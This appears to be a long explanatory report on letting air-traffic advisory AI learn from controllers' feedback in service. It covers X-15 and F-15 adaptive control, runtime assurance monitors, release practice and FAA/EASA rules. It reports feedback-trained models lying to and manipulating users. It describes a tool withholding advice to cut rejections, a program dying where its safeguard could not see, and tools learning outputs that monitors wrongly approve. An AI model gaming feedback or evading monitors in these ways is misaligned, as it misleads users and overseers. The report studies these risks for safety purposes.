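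The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues did not use real users, and they chose settings where they expected problems. Their experiment therefore shows that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators on factual and coding questions.

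Later work has added evidence from people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as replies confirming a user's story of being persecuted. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up marks than average. Users rated only the reply they received, so the marks do not show whether they would have preferred a more careful one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in Britain, the United States and India that separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.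 It does not test whether training on thumbs-up marks would produce those tactics.

Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It decided against using users' reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and seldom give one to a useful clarifying question. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies, and used reactions only to help select training examples.

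Annotators' preferences could mislead too. Meta trained a *reward model* to predict which reply people would prefer. For version 12, this model scored the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but real users engaged less than before. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far in raising the reward model's scores.

### What changes when the users are controllers

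A controller is better placed than a chatbot user to recognise a bad answer, and is unlikely to want flattery from a heading tool. The nearest equivalent to flattery would be proposing whatever the controller already had in mind. Some of MAHALO's controllers agreed more with advice based on their own habits, so training a tool on whether controllers accept its advice could unintentionally teach it to do this.

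Controllers would also provide far less feedback. If 100 controller positions each received an advisory every ten seconds, day and night, they would receive 864,000 a day. At that rate, it would take more than five weeks to match the number of requests that Cursor's Tab model handles in two hours. Jackson and colleagues find users' reactions so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Frequent updates based on a few controllers' reactions would mostly follow the noise.

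### When fewer rejections mean less checking

Suppose 5% of a tool's advisories are wrong and controllers catch 60% of those. If they never reject a correct advisory, they reject 3% of all advisories. As they come to trust the tool, they check less carefully and catch only 30% of the wrong ones. Rejections fall to 1.5%, so the tool appears to have improved, although its error rate is still 5%. The table compares this tool with one that did improve.

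| Per 1,000 advisories | At first | Controllers check less | Tool makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Share that controllers catch | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Rejected | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 35 | 10 |

The last two columns have the same number of rejections, but controllers accept 3.5 times as many wrong advisories in one as in the other. Nobody could tell the two apart from the acceptance record. A program trained on that record would also treat the 35 wrong advisories as correct answers. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average per advisory would rise from 0.72 to 0.735 as the controllers' checking got worse.

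The drop from 60% to 30% is an assumption, but good evidence supports its direction. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct errors labelled as coming from AI if a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

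As a tool improves, controllers may become less likely to catch its remaining errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people were less likely to notice a failure when the automation failed less often, and reports that experts become complacent as well as novices. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists slower responses by controllers when automation handles routine tasks.

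Experts working on their own tasks seem less prone to automation bias. Nine studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it, but five of them used online workers with no stake in the result. Three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. But in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five domain experts accepted a drone's wrong decision and believed it had found a person who was not there.

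People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If the controllers in the example rejected 4% of the 950 correct advisories, they would add 38 rejections to the 30 justified ones. More than half of the rejections would train the tool not to give good advice.

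A *blind audit* can measure the error rate without relying on the controllers who use the tool. A second controller receives a random sample of recorded situations and judges several possible headings for each, without knowing which one the tool proposed or what the first controller did. If 5% of the advisories are wrong, a sample of 475 situations estimates that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. At fifteen seconds per judgement, judging only the tool's headings would take about two hours, and judging the alternatives would add to that.

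One reviewer per case may not be enough. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model before and after training it on cases where three annotators had agreed. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator per test case, its accuracy stayed at 59.0%, because single judgements were too noisy to show the improvement. On test cases where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. For the heading tool, using three reviewers per case would raise the two hours of reviewing time to six.

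An operator could also insert known errors into simulator sessions and count how many the controllers catch. Dividing the rejection rate by the catch rate estimates the tool's error rate. In the example, this is 1.5% divided by 30%, or 5%. The method works only if the rejection rate excludes rejections of good advice. Controllers may also be more alert in a simulator, which would make the tool look better than it is.

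### Outcomes of advice that nobody followed

When a controller replaces a heading that the tool suggested, there is no record of what would have happened if the aircraft had flown it. If the tool makes no suggestion, there isn't even a rejection to record. Composer, a coding model, exploited a similar gap by asking questions instead of making risky edits.

A heading tool could likewise lower its rejection rate by withholding advice in hard cases. Suppose it advises on 1,000 conflicts and controllers reject 30 of its proposals, half of them in the 100 hardest conflicts. If it learns to give no advice on those 100, controllers reject 15 proposals out of 900, and the rejection rate falls from 3% to 1.7%. But they also lose the tool's help where they probably need it most. The operator should track the share of conflicts in which the tool gives advice, and the training should penalise the tool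 for giving none where it was due.

Delayed checks can show whether accepted advice was good. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes measuring how many accepted characters programmers keep, as well as the acceptance rate. An air traffic provider could check ten minutes after each advisory whether the aircraft had stayed far enough from others, how far it had flown off its route, and whether the controller had needed to issue another correction. The last check matters because a controller can correct a poor heading well enough that the final separation is adequate.

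When a controller rejects a heading the model suggested, a simulator can estimate what would have happened by replaying the traffic with that heading. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the replay runs, because the controller would have handled the other aircraft differently too.

Another way to fill the gap is to vary the advice at random, as Cursor's method does. In air traffic control, a tool could vary its advice only among headings that an independent check had already found safe. It would learn which of these headings controllers prefer and which cause the least delay, but it would learn nothing about the dangerous headings.

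### Careless and deliberate bad feedback

Some feedback is wrong because of how the software records it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that logs a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the software records that they rejected the suggestion. It could make the same mistake with a controller who is busy with another aircraft, or record an acceptance if it treated silence as consent. It would be safer to record silence as no answer.

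Users can also mislead a model on purpose. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason feedback may be unreliable, and warn that a user might train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. The accounts from OpenAI and Cursor describe no such attack. Among controllers, careless answers seem more likely than sabotage, but a controller who dislikes the tool could reject everything it proposes, and those rejections would have a large effect because so few other controllers give feedback.

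One remedy is to give more weight to people whose answers have proved reliable. Suppose several controllers each say whether a heading is safe, and they make errors independently. If a controller is right with probability q, the best weight for their answer is ln(q / (1 − q)). A controller who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two others who are right 80% and 60% of the time, whose weights are 1.39 and 0.41.

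These weights should come from blind audits, not from how often a controller agrees with colleagues. Otherwise, a controller who alone notices a real fault would lose influence for disagreeing. Estimating the weights also takes a fair amount of data. With 30 audited answers, the estimated accuracy of a controller who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to justify fine distinctions between controllers.

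Another remedy is to limit how much any one source can contribute. Meta allows no single chat character to supply more than 3% of the conversations it selects for training. A limit that low could not work at a facility with eight certified controllers, because even equal shares would be 12.5% each. Suppose the limit is 20%, and one controller has supplied 500 of 1,000 corrections. The operator could keep only 125 of that controller's corrections alongside the other 500, and would have to discard 375 that may all be right.

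The limit would also need to apply within each kind of situation. A controller who supplies 10% of all corrections may have supplied every correction about an unusual military closure, and the tool would then learn that person's habit or mistake as the rule. The operator could hold such corrections until a second controller confirms them. This would rule out live updates for rare situations, where a single wrong answer would have the most influence.

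## Aircraft whose control laws changed in flight

Engineers have long flown aircraft whose control systems adjusted themselves many times a second, without anyone testing each new setting before it took effect. These systems adapted to sensor readings, not to feedback from people, so their record helps us judge how dangerous it can be to change a system in service but gives no evidence about the quality of experts' feedback.

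### How the X-15 set its own gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its highest flight reached 354,200 feet. At such heights the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to have much effect, so small rockets turned the aircraft instead. The surfaces quickly became effective again as it descended.

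A damping system moves these surfaces to oppose unwanted rotation, and its *gain* is how far they move for each degree per second of rotation. With a gain of 0.2, a roll of 10 degrees per second produces 2 degrees of movement. The system needs a high gain in thin air, but in dense air the same gain makes it overcorrect one way and then the other. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, while the third had the MH-96, an adaptive system that set them automatically.

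NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 kept the gain at the edge of instability, where the system just begins to oscillate. It worked in a continuous loop:

1. A filter picked out oscillation at the frequency where instability would first appear.
2. The system compared the size of that oscillation with a fixed reference.
3. It raised the gain if the oscillation was too small and lowered it if the oscillation was too large.

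If the control surfaces lost three-quarters of their effect, the gain would ideally quadruple, so the aircraft would respond to the stick as before. The designers did not need precise aerodynamic data in advance, and the system did not need to measure airspeed.

In 65 flights, the MH-96 had only two persistent failures that affected its performance. It also worked when engineers coated one tail surface with half an inch of experimental material. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight. It was better during re-entry, because its high gain damped out oscillations before the forces on the aircraft built up.

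However, turbulence and electrical noise could disturb the signal that controlled the gain. Both contain some oscillation at the same frequency, so they drove the gain below its ideal value. Large, slow commands saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, which let the gain climb too high. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

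### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs a high-altitude research flight that Major Michael Adams flew in the third X-15. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, and the noise repeatedly drove the control gains down.

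Low gain would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets, arming them when the average gain reached 90% and disarming them at 60%. The noise therefore left Adams without automatic rocket control for most of the time he needed it. Thompson and Welsh note that he had no indication that it was off, and that the rockets happened to come back on just as he began each planned manoeuvre.

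The nose had meanwhile begun to drift to the right. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a precise-tracking mode that pilots used only occasionally. About three minutes after launch, he took manual control of the rockets. He appears to have read the display as if it were in its normal mode, and he turned the aircraft further off course. It was flying sideways when it entered a spin at about 240,000 feet.

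During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the oscillation that would have lowered the gains, so the gains rose to their maximum. A safety circuit made matters worse by cutting off the yaw damping. Its designers had set it to treat a yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a sign of a broken gyroscope.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet in an inverted dive. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air got denser, but it stayed too high. Seven seconds later, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams no longer had effective control of either. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and he was killed.

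### How much the adaptive system was to blame

The MH-96 caused this oscillation, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the resulting structural loads destroyed the aircraft. But they consider the main causes to be that managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment, that the aircraft was not designed to warn Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable, and that the ground controllers did not warn him either. Ground staff had seen erratic data since the first minute, but two minutes later the flight controller still told him he looked "real good". Barshi and colleagues judge that the controller could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the flight when the malfunctions became clear.

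The original accident board had also speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, but they conclude that he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

Thompson and Welsh similarly conclude that the adaptive system was partly responsible. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented this failure. But adaptation was meant to cope with such practical compromises, and the designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

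*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the accident, which was then still the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed vehicles have carried such systems, so the statistic is weak, and the mechanism of the accident matters more. The gain had come to serve a second purpose besides damping, so an error that was harmless for damping disabled the rockets. The same could happen with an advisory tool if another program used its confidence to decide when to alert a supervisor. Retraining that made the tool more confident would also reduce the alerts, even if nobody had changed the alerting program.

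Later engineers have tried to rule out such failures mathematically. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the fatal conditions and proposed a "provably correct" adaptive design. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so it may not hold for the real aircraft if the model is inaccurate.

NASA (2015) describes how Jeb Orr, an engineer on the later review, traced the oscillation with describing function analysis, a classical way of calculating when a nonlinear control system will oscillate. Orr warns that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem, because a simulation covers only the cases someone chooses to run. The calculation works well for a simple controller, but engineers have no comparably simple equations for a large neural network that gives traffic advice.

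### A neural network on an F-15

In early 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with an adaptive neural network that was meant to keep the aircraft controllable after damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the system. A reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. A conventional controller, using a simplified model of the real aircraft, then calculated the control-surface movements needed to match that response. If the aircraft still responded differently, the network added a correction, without having to identify what had failed.

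The network was tiny. It had 23 adjustable weights, seven for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, and each weight multiplied one input. Leaving out a damping term that restrains the weights, the learning rule changed each one at a rate of

G × error × input,

where G sets the speed of learning and the sign is chosen to reduce the error. If G is 0.5, the error 0.2 and the input 1, the weight changes by 0.1 per second. The system updated the weights 80 times a second, so each step would be 0.00125.

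To restrict this learning, the engineers limited the size of each weight and created a *dead zone*, a range of small errors that the network ignored. They set the dead zone by simulating an aircraft with no failures in moderately aggressive manoeuvres, then adding 20% to the errors they observed. For example, if the error reached 5 units, the network would learn only from errors above 6.

In the first test, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the failure, and finally with the failure and the network.

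The network generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft became harder to control in roll, where the pilots tended to get into oscillations. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other.

The second test made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports results for several settings of this test. Without the network, the gain of the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 46% at the mildest of these settings before the aircraft became unstable, and by about 7% at the most severe.

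Engaging the network improved these margins and brought the response closer to the reference model. The network was flown only up to the second most severe setting, and the more demanding formation and tracking tasks were still unfinished when Bosworth wrote. Its weights also did not settle while the pilot kept manoeuvring.

The network's goal, reducing the tracking error, was part of the problem. It had no measurement of the stability margin, so once the aircraft tracked the reference model well enough, the learning rule did nothing to make it safer.

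An advisory tool and its user could reinforce each other's adjustments, much as the pilots and the F-15 did. Suppose a controller believes that a tool always leaves too much space, so she routinely reduces the spacing it proposes by a mile. Each correction would look like valid feedback. If the tool proposes 8 miles, she changes it to 7. If the tool then learns to propose 7, she may change that to 6, and another round would reduce the spacing to the 5-mile minimum.

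### Limits on what may change

Limiting the adjustable numbers would stop that drift. The developers could let live learning change only the preferred gap, keep it between 7 and 10 miles, and allow it to move by no more than 0.1 miles a day. Even if every correction pushed the same way, the gap would take 30 days to cross that range, which gives someone time to notice.

NASA built a similar restriction into its large rocket, the Space Launch System. A fixed-gain controller provides basic control, and an adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. According to NASA, engineers tested the software in 2013 on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories.

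A value can be within its limits and still be wrong for the situation. The X-15's maximum gain was useful in near-vacuum, but it helped destroy the aircraft in denser air. Limits that varied with flight conditions would have been better, but the system would have needed reliable information about those conditions during an electrical fault. Similarly, a 7-mile gap between aircraft may be generous in calm weather but too small when thunderstorms could force either one to turn.

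Limits on individual weights also become less informative as a network grows. If an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1, and each weight moves by 0.01 in the same direction, the output changes by 10. For a large network, engineers would have to limit the network's advice directly.

### A monitor, a switching rule and a backup

*Runtime assurance* limits behaviour with a simpler safety system, without restricting the actions the complex controller can propose. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft will stay within safe limits, and a switching rule determines when control passes from the complex controller to a backup that engineers have verified in advance.

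The F-15 separated its functions in a similar way. The network ran on a research processor with no duplicate, while the safety-critical computers held the limits and safety monitors. On the X-15, simple fixed-gain channels always ran alongside the adaptive ones, so they kept the gain above a usable minimum without having to be switched on. But they could not stop it from rising too high, and excessive gain caused the final oscillation.

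The switching rule must trigger the backup while the backup can still succeed. In the earlier example of two aircraft on crossing tracks, suppose the backup can turn the eastbound aircraft by up to 30 degrees in either direction. If we treat turns as instantaneous, the backup must turn it within 4 minutes and 11 seconds to keep the aircraft at least 5 miles apart. A monitor that switched only when they were 10 miles apart, twice the legal minimum, would do so after 4 minutes and 19 seconds, which is too late. Allowing 30 seconds for the controller and pilot to respond brings the deadline forward to 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

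A monitor can also be wrong. The X-15's gyroscope check worked as intended, but its designers had not allowed for a spin, and the check removed damping when the aircraft needed it. A traffic monitor that uses the same faulty radar track as the advisory tool will make the same mistake as the tool. The switch may also confuse the controller, who has to notice that different software is now giving the advice.

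### Plans that are unsafe before any limit is crossed

Runtime assurance is harder in air traffic control, because a plan can be bad long before two aircraft come close. Suppose a tool sends one aircraft a minute through an opening in a line of storms. At 480 knots they are 8 nautical miles apart, so every pair is legally separated. Controllers in the next sector then limit arrivals to one every two minutes. After 20 minutes, ten aircraft are waiting to enter that sector, and the controller must find room for them beside the storms.

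The mistake was to commit too many aircraft to a route with no alternative. A monitor that checked distances would have approved every instruction, and by the time it predicted a loss of separation, the backup might have had no clear turn available.

Better monitors can catch some of these plans. A monitor could check whether aircraft would stay apart if the controller gave no further instructions, the standard Bluebird's instructors applied. To catch the storm problem, it would also have to predict the next sector's capacity and the space available for holding aircraft. As the monitor takes on more of the controller's planning, it becomes harder to verify and loses the main advantage of a simple monitor.

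The delay also makes it hard to learn from the outcome. The F-15's network received a new error signal 80 times a second. In the storm example, the consequences appear 20 minutes after the first poor instruction, and by then several other decisions may have contributed. An experienced controller could object at the start, but only if someone asks about the whole plan rather than one heading at a time.

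### Running a new version silently

With a versioned update, an operator can look for faults before anyone follows the new advice. In *silent parallel running*, the new version receives the same live traffic data as the old one, but controllers see only the old version's advice. The operator records and compares the advice from both versions.

This also saves experts' time. If the two versions differ on 40 of 1,000 conflicts, three reviewers who each judge all 40 at fifteen seconds per case will spend 30 minutes in total. They would also need to check a random sample of the other 960, because two versions that learned from the same records may share a fault.

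If the new version makes no dangerous proposals in 1,000 independent conflicts, its true rate of dangerous proposals could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Advice given every ten seconds about the same conflict does not count as independent evidence.

Silent running also cannot show what would happen if people followed the new advice. In the storm example, the new version might propose sending the second aircraft through the opening, but it would never be tested on the queue of ten. The operator would not learn how controllers react to the advice either. The F-15's roll oscillation involved a pilot responding to the aircraft, an interaction that a silent test would have left out.

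### Releasing in stages

The operator eventually has to let people use the new version, and can start where mistakes are easiest to correct. The F-15 team made the simulated instability more severe step by step. At each step, the pilots first flew without the network and engaged it only after the engineers had cleared the condition. For a heading tool, the stages might be a simulator, then one sector in light traffic, then the same sector at busier times.

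Each stage provides evidence only about the conditions it includes. The experiment that disrupted Adams's flight had flown on the X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, so the team accepted it for all flights. Its motor arced only in the thinner air higher up. Similarly, a tool that worked well through a quiet spring could fail in the first summer storms.

A trial held in the right conditions can also miss a rare fault. If a fault appears on average once in 2,000 hours, a 500-hour trial has only about a 22% chance of revealing it. Running the trial in more sectors would accumulate hours faster but expose more traffic to the fault.

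Another disadvantage of staged release is that different versions are in use at once. The three X-15s ended up with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. Orr says this caused no trouble on 99% of flights but led to confusion when something went wrong. A controller who moved between two sectors with different versions of a tool could be confused in the same way.

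Engineers often changed the flight-critical software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test AI pilots. They made the changes between flights and kept a safety pilot aboard who could take over. This approach allows much faster revision than a yearly release while keeping the software fixed during each flight.

A safety pilot can protect only against faults that a person can notice and correct in time. Adams was a trained test pilot, but he had no indication that the rockets were disarmed. An air traffic controller on duty also has less attention to spare than someone whose main task is to watch one aircraft, so an air traffic provider could not treat the controller as a full substitute for a safety pilot.

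### Returning to the last good version

If a fault appears after release, the operator can restore an earlier version. This requires stored copies of the model, its settings and any other software that has to match it. The operator should also practise the procedure and decide in advance what will trigger it and who may order it.

The return should not depend on the busiest person remembering to act. Adams could have disengaged the MH-96, but he was dealing with several malfunctions at once. In an air traffic centre, a supervisor could order the return, or software could make it automatically and clearly notify the controllers.

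Restoring the software does not undo instructions that pilots have already followed. OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. An air traffic tool giving advice every ten seconds at one position would produce 8,640 advisories in that time. Even an immediate rollback would leave aircraft on the headings and levels that the faulty version suggested. The controller would need a list of those aircraft and enough time to check and redirect them, so the operator might have to restrict new traffic first.

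It can also be difficult to identify the last good version. Suppose a tool gets a new release each month, and in June someone discovers a fault it learned in February. The May version has the same fault. Going back to the January version removes it but also discards four months of useful corrections, and that version may no longer suit the airspace if routes have changed since. Controllers may also have adapted to the faulty advice, so their corrections from those months need checking before anyone uses them to train a replacement.

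Live updates make it harder to return to a safe version of the model because they don't produce a series of tested versions. The operator could save a copy every hour, but someone would still have to test those copies to find one that was safe to restore.

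## Which changes in service the regulators allow

The operator of an air traffic tool usually needs a regulator's approval to change it. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to set out the evidence they expect for machine-learning systems, both starting with models that stay fixed in use. The US regulator of medical devices has gone further and lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance.

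### Learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides AI systems by whether they change in operation. Developers train *learned AI* offline and assess it before anyone relies on it, and it then stays the same in use. They may use data recorded in service to train a new version, but that version must go through safety assurance again, which includes all the work and evidence needed to justify calling its risks acceptable. *Learning AI* keeps changing while in use. Nobody can assess each version, so the evidence has to cover the learning process.

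The FAA classes a system as learned AI if its model is frozen or updated in versions, and as learning AI if it updates live. A heading tool that its developers retrain every July on controllers' corrections is learned AI. The FAA therefore allows a system to learn from experts while in service, but wants each update tested before it takes effect.

Even learned AI is hard to certify. In conventional engineering, designers derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and can explain why it is there. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can trace any of them back to a requirement. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI once engineers have developed new methods of showing compliance. In 2024, it estimated that internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety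 Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority. It warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate, or something that doesn't apply elsewhere, and become less safe than it was when approved. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. It expects methods for assuring their safety to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, which means until at least the second half of 2027.

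The FAA first published the roadmap in August 2024, according to an FAA (2024) presentation. The agency calls it a living document but does not appear to have issued a second edition. The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems in flight. It explicitly excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, so a tool that proposes headings to reduce delay would fall outside it. It is still the clearest guide to how the FAA thinks about systems that change.

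The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable for a system's behaviour unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. Live learning from controllers would complicate this. If one controller's corrections led a tool to give bad advice and a colleague followed it, the designer would be accountable for a version of the tool that he or she had never seen.

### Why testing cannot keep up with live updates

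Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If it does, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Guidance for certifying airliners limits failures classed as hazardous, the second most serious kind, to about one in ten million flight hours. An air traffic tool might have a different target, but this figure gives a sense of the scale. Setting 3/n to one in ten million gives n = 30 million hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. One working position in use day and night would take over 3,400 years to accumulate 30 million hours, and 100 positions would take 34 years.

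Every update produces a new system with no hours in service. The table shows how much evidence 100 positions could provide about each version before the next one replaced it, if nothing went wrong.

| New version every | Hours of service per version | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 876,000 | 1 in 292,000 hours |
| Month | 73,000 | 1 in 24,000 hours |
| Day | 2,400 | 1 in 800 hours |
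| Hour | 100 | 1 in 33 hours |

A tool that learned from every correction would change more than once an hour, so its service record would contain almost no evidence about the current version.

The yearly version also misses the target, by a factor of about 34. Nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates through operation alone, whether or not the system learns. For conventional software, engineers rely mostly on showing from the design that each part implements a requirement. They have much less of this evidence for a neural network, so they have to rely more on testing.

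Simulation can supply hours faster. A thousand copies of BluebirdDT, each running at about 50 times real time, could simulate 30 million hours in 25 days. That is fast enough for a release every month or two, but far too slow for a live update. These hours count only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as real traffic does. Someone must also recognise the failures, and a program that detects losses of separation would miss some of them, because Bluebird's instructors failed agents that had never lost separation.

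### Ways to keep the evidence after an update

The count need not return to zero if engineers can show how much an update changed. Suppose the yearly version in the table has completed its 876,000 hours without a failure, giving one advisory every ten seconds, or about 315 million in total. Its successor gives different advice in one case in 1,000. The earlier record still applies where the two agree, so the operator has to test only the cases where they differ. Testing about 315,000 of these without a dangerous proposal would limit the added risk to the same 1 in 292,000 hours.

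That is a thousandth of the original work, but each update adds its own bound to the total, so the new version's bound is twice the original's and after ten such updates it would be 11 times the original's. The method also requires a reliable way to find the cases where the versions differ, such as running the new version silently alongside the old one, whereas a live update takes effect before anyone has looked for those cases.

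Another approach is to test the learning process itself, as the FAA says an assurance strategy for learning AI must. Developers would have to show that every version the process can produce is safe. They could try to prove this, but the proofs for learning with a mentor depend on strong assumptions, such as a mentor who answers every question. They could also estimate the risk from past updates. If a tool had updated itself daily for 1,000 days without becoming dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the chance of the next update making it dangerous would be 0.3%. At one update a day, that still allows about one dangerous update a year. The estimate also assumes that future updates resemble past ones, and a new route or a batch of careless corrections could make that false.

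Developers can make the problem much smaller by limiting what may change. In the earlier example, live learning could adjust only the preferred gap between aircraft, within a range of 7 to 10 miles. In steps of 0.1 miles, this gives 31 settings. The developers could test all 31 before release, so each change in service would select a version they had already tested. This works for one number, but eight numbers with 31 settings each have more than 850 billion combinations, and a neural network has far more than eight adjustable numbers.

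Runtime assurance bases the safety argument on a monitor and backup that do not change, rather than on the learning component. Suppose the component proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such proposal in 10,000. If the misses are independent of the component's errors, a dangerous proposal gets through about once in ten million hours.

Live learning threatens that independence. In the Atari experiments, the program learned to die in a position that its fixed safeguard did not recognise. A tool that controllers reward for short routes could similarly gradually learn to propose headings that the monitor wrongly approves. To prevent this, the monitor would have to catch every dangerous proposal, however often the tool made one.

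The FAA proposes research on runtime assurance for learned systems and lists three questions that anyone proposing such a design must answer: whether the developers built the monitor's model correctly, how confident they can be that the backup is safe, and why, if the backup guarantees safety, they don't use it all the time. An air traffic provider could answer the last question by showing that the backup is safe but inefficient. For example, a rule that stops every doubtful climb would keep aircraft apart but hold many of them at low levels, where they burn more fuel.

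### What Europe has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first issued guidance and is now turning it into rules. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sorts AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the system supports a person, who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority. The heading tool is at Level 1 as long as the controller passes on each instruction. If it sent instructions to aircraft by data link and the controller could only cancel them, it would move to Level 2.

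EASA introduces the term *learning assurance* for finding and correcting errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and performs well on new data. The paper distinguishes the training phase from the operational phase, in which the model applies what it has learned. That division suits a model finished before approval. A model that is updated live has no point at which training ends and assessment of the finished model can begin.

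EASA also limits how critical the first applications may be. Air traffic software has an assurance level from 1 to 4, with 1 the most demanding. EASA will initially accept models trained by supervised learning only at levels 3 and 4. It will accept models trained by unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, only at level 4, because methods for showing that such models generalise are less mature. A tool whose errors could directly cause a collision might therefore be too critical for any learned model, even a frozen one.

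These restrictions concern how a system is trained, not when. The 2024 paper left reinforcement learning for a later edition. EASA (2026) then proposed a third issue that adds it, along with Level 3 systems and AI based on explicit rules and logic, and invited comments until 12 August 2026. Approving reinforcement learning would not mean approving live updates, because the method can also be used before a system enters service. Tran and colleagues used it to train their conflict solver from stored answers before testing, while Cursor used it to retrain a code editor on users' reactions every two hours or less.

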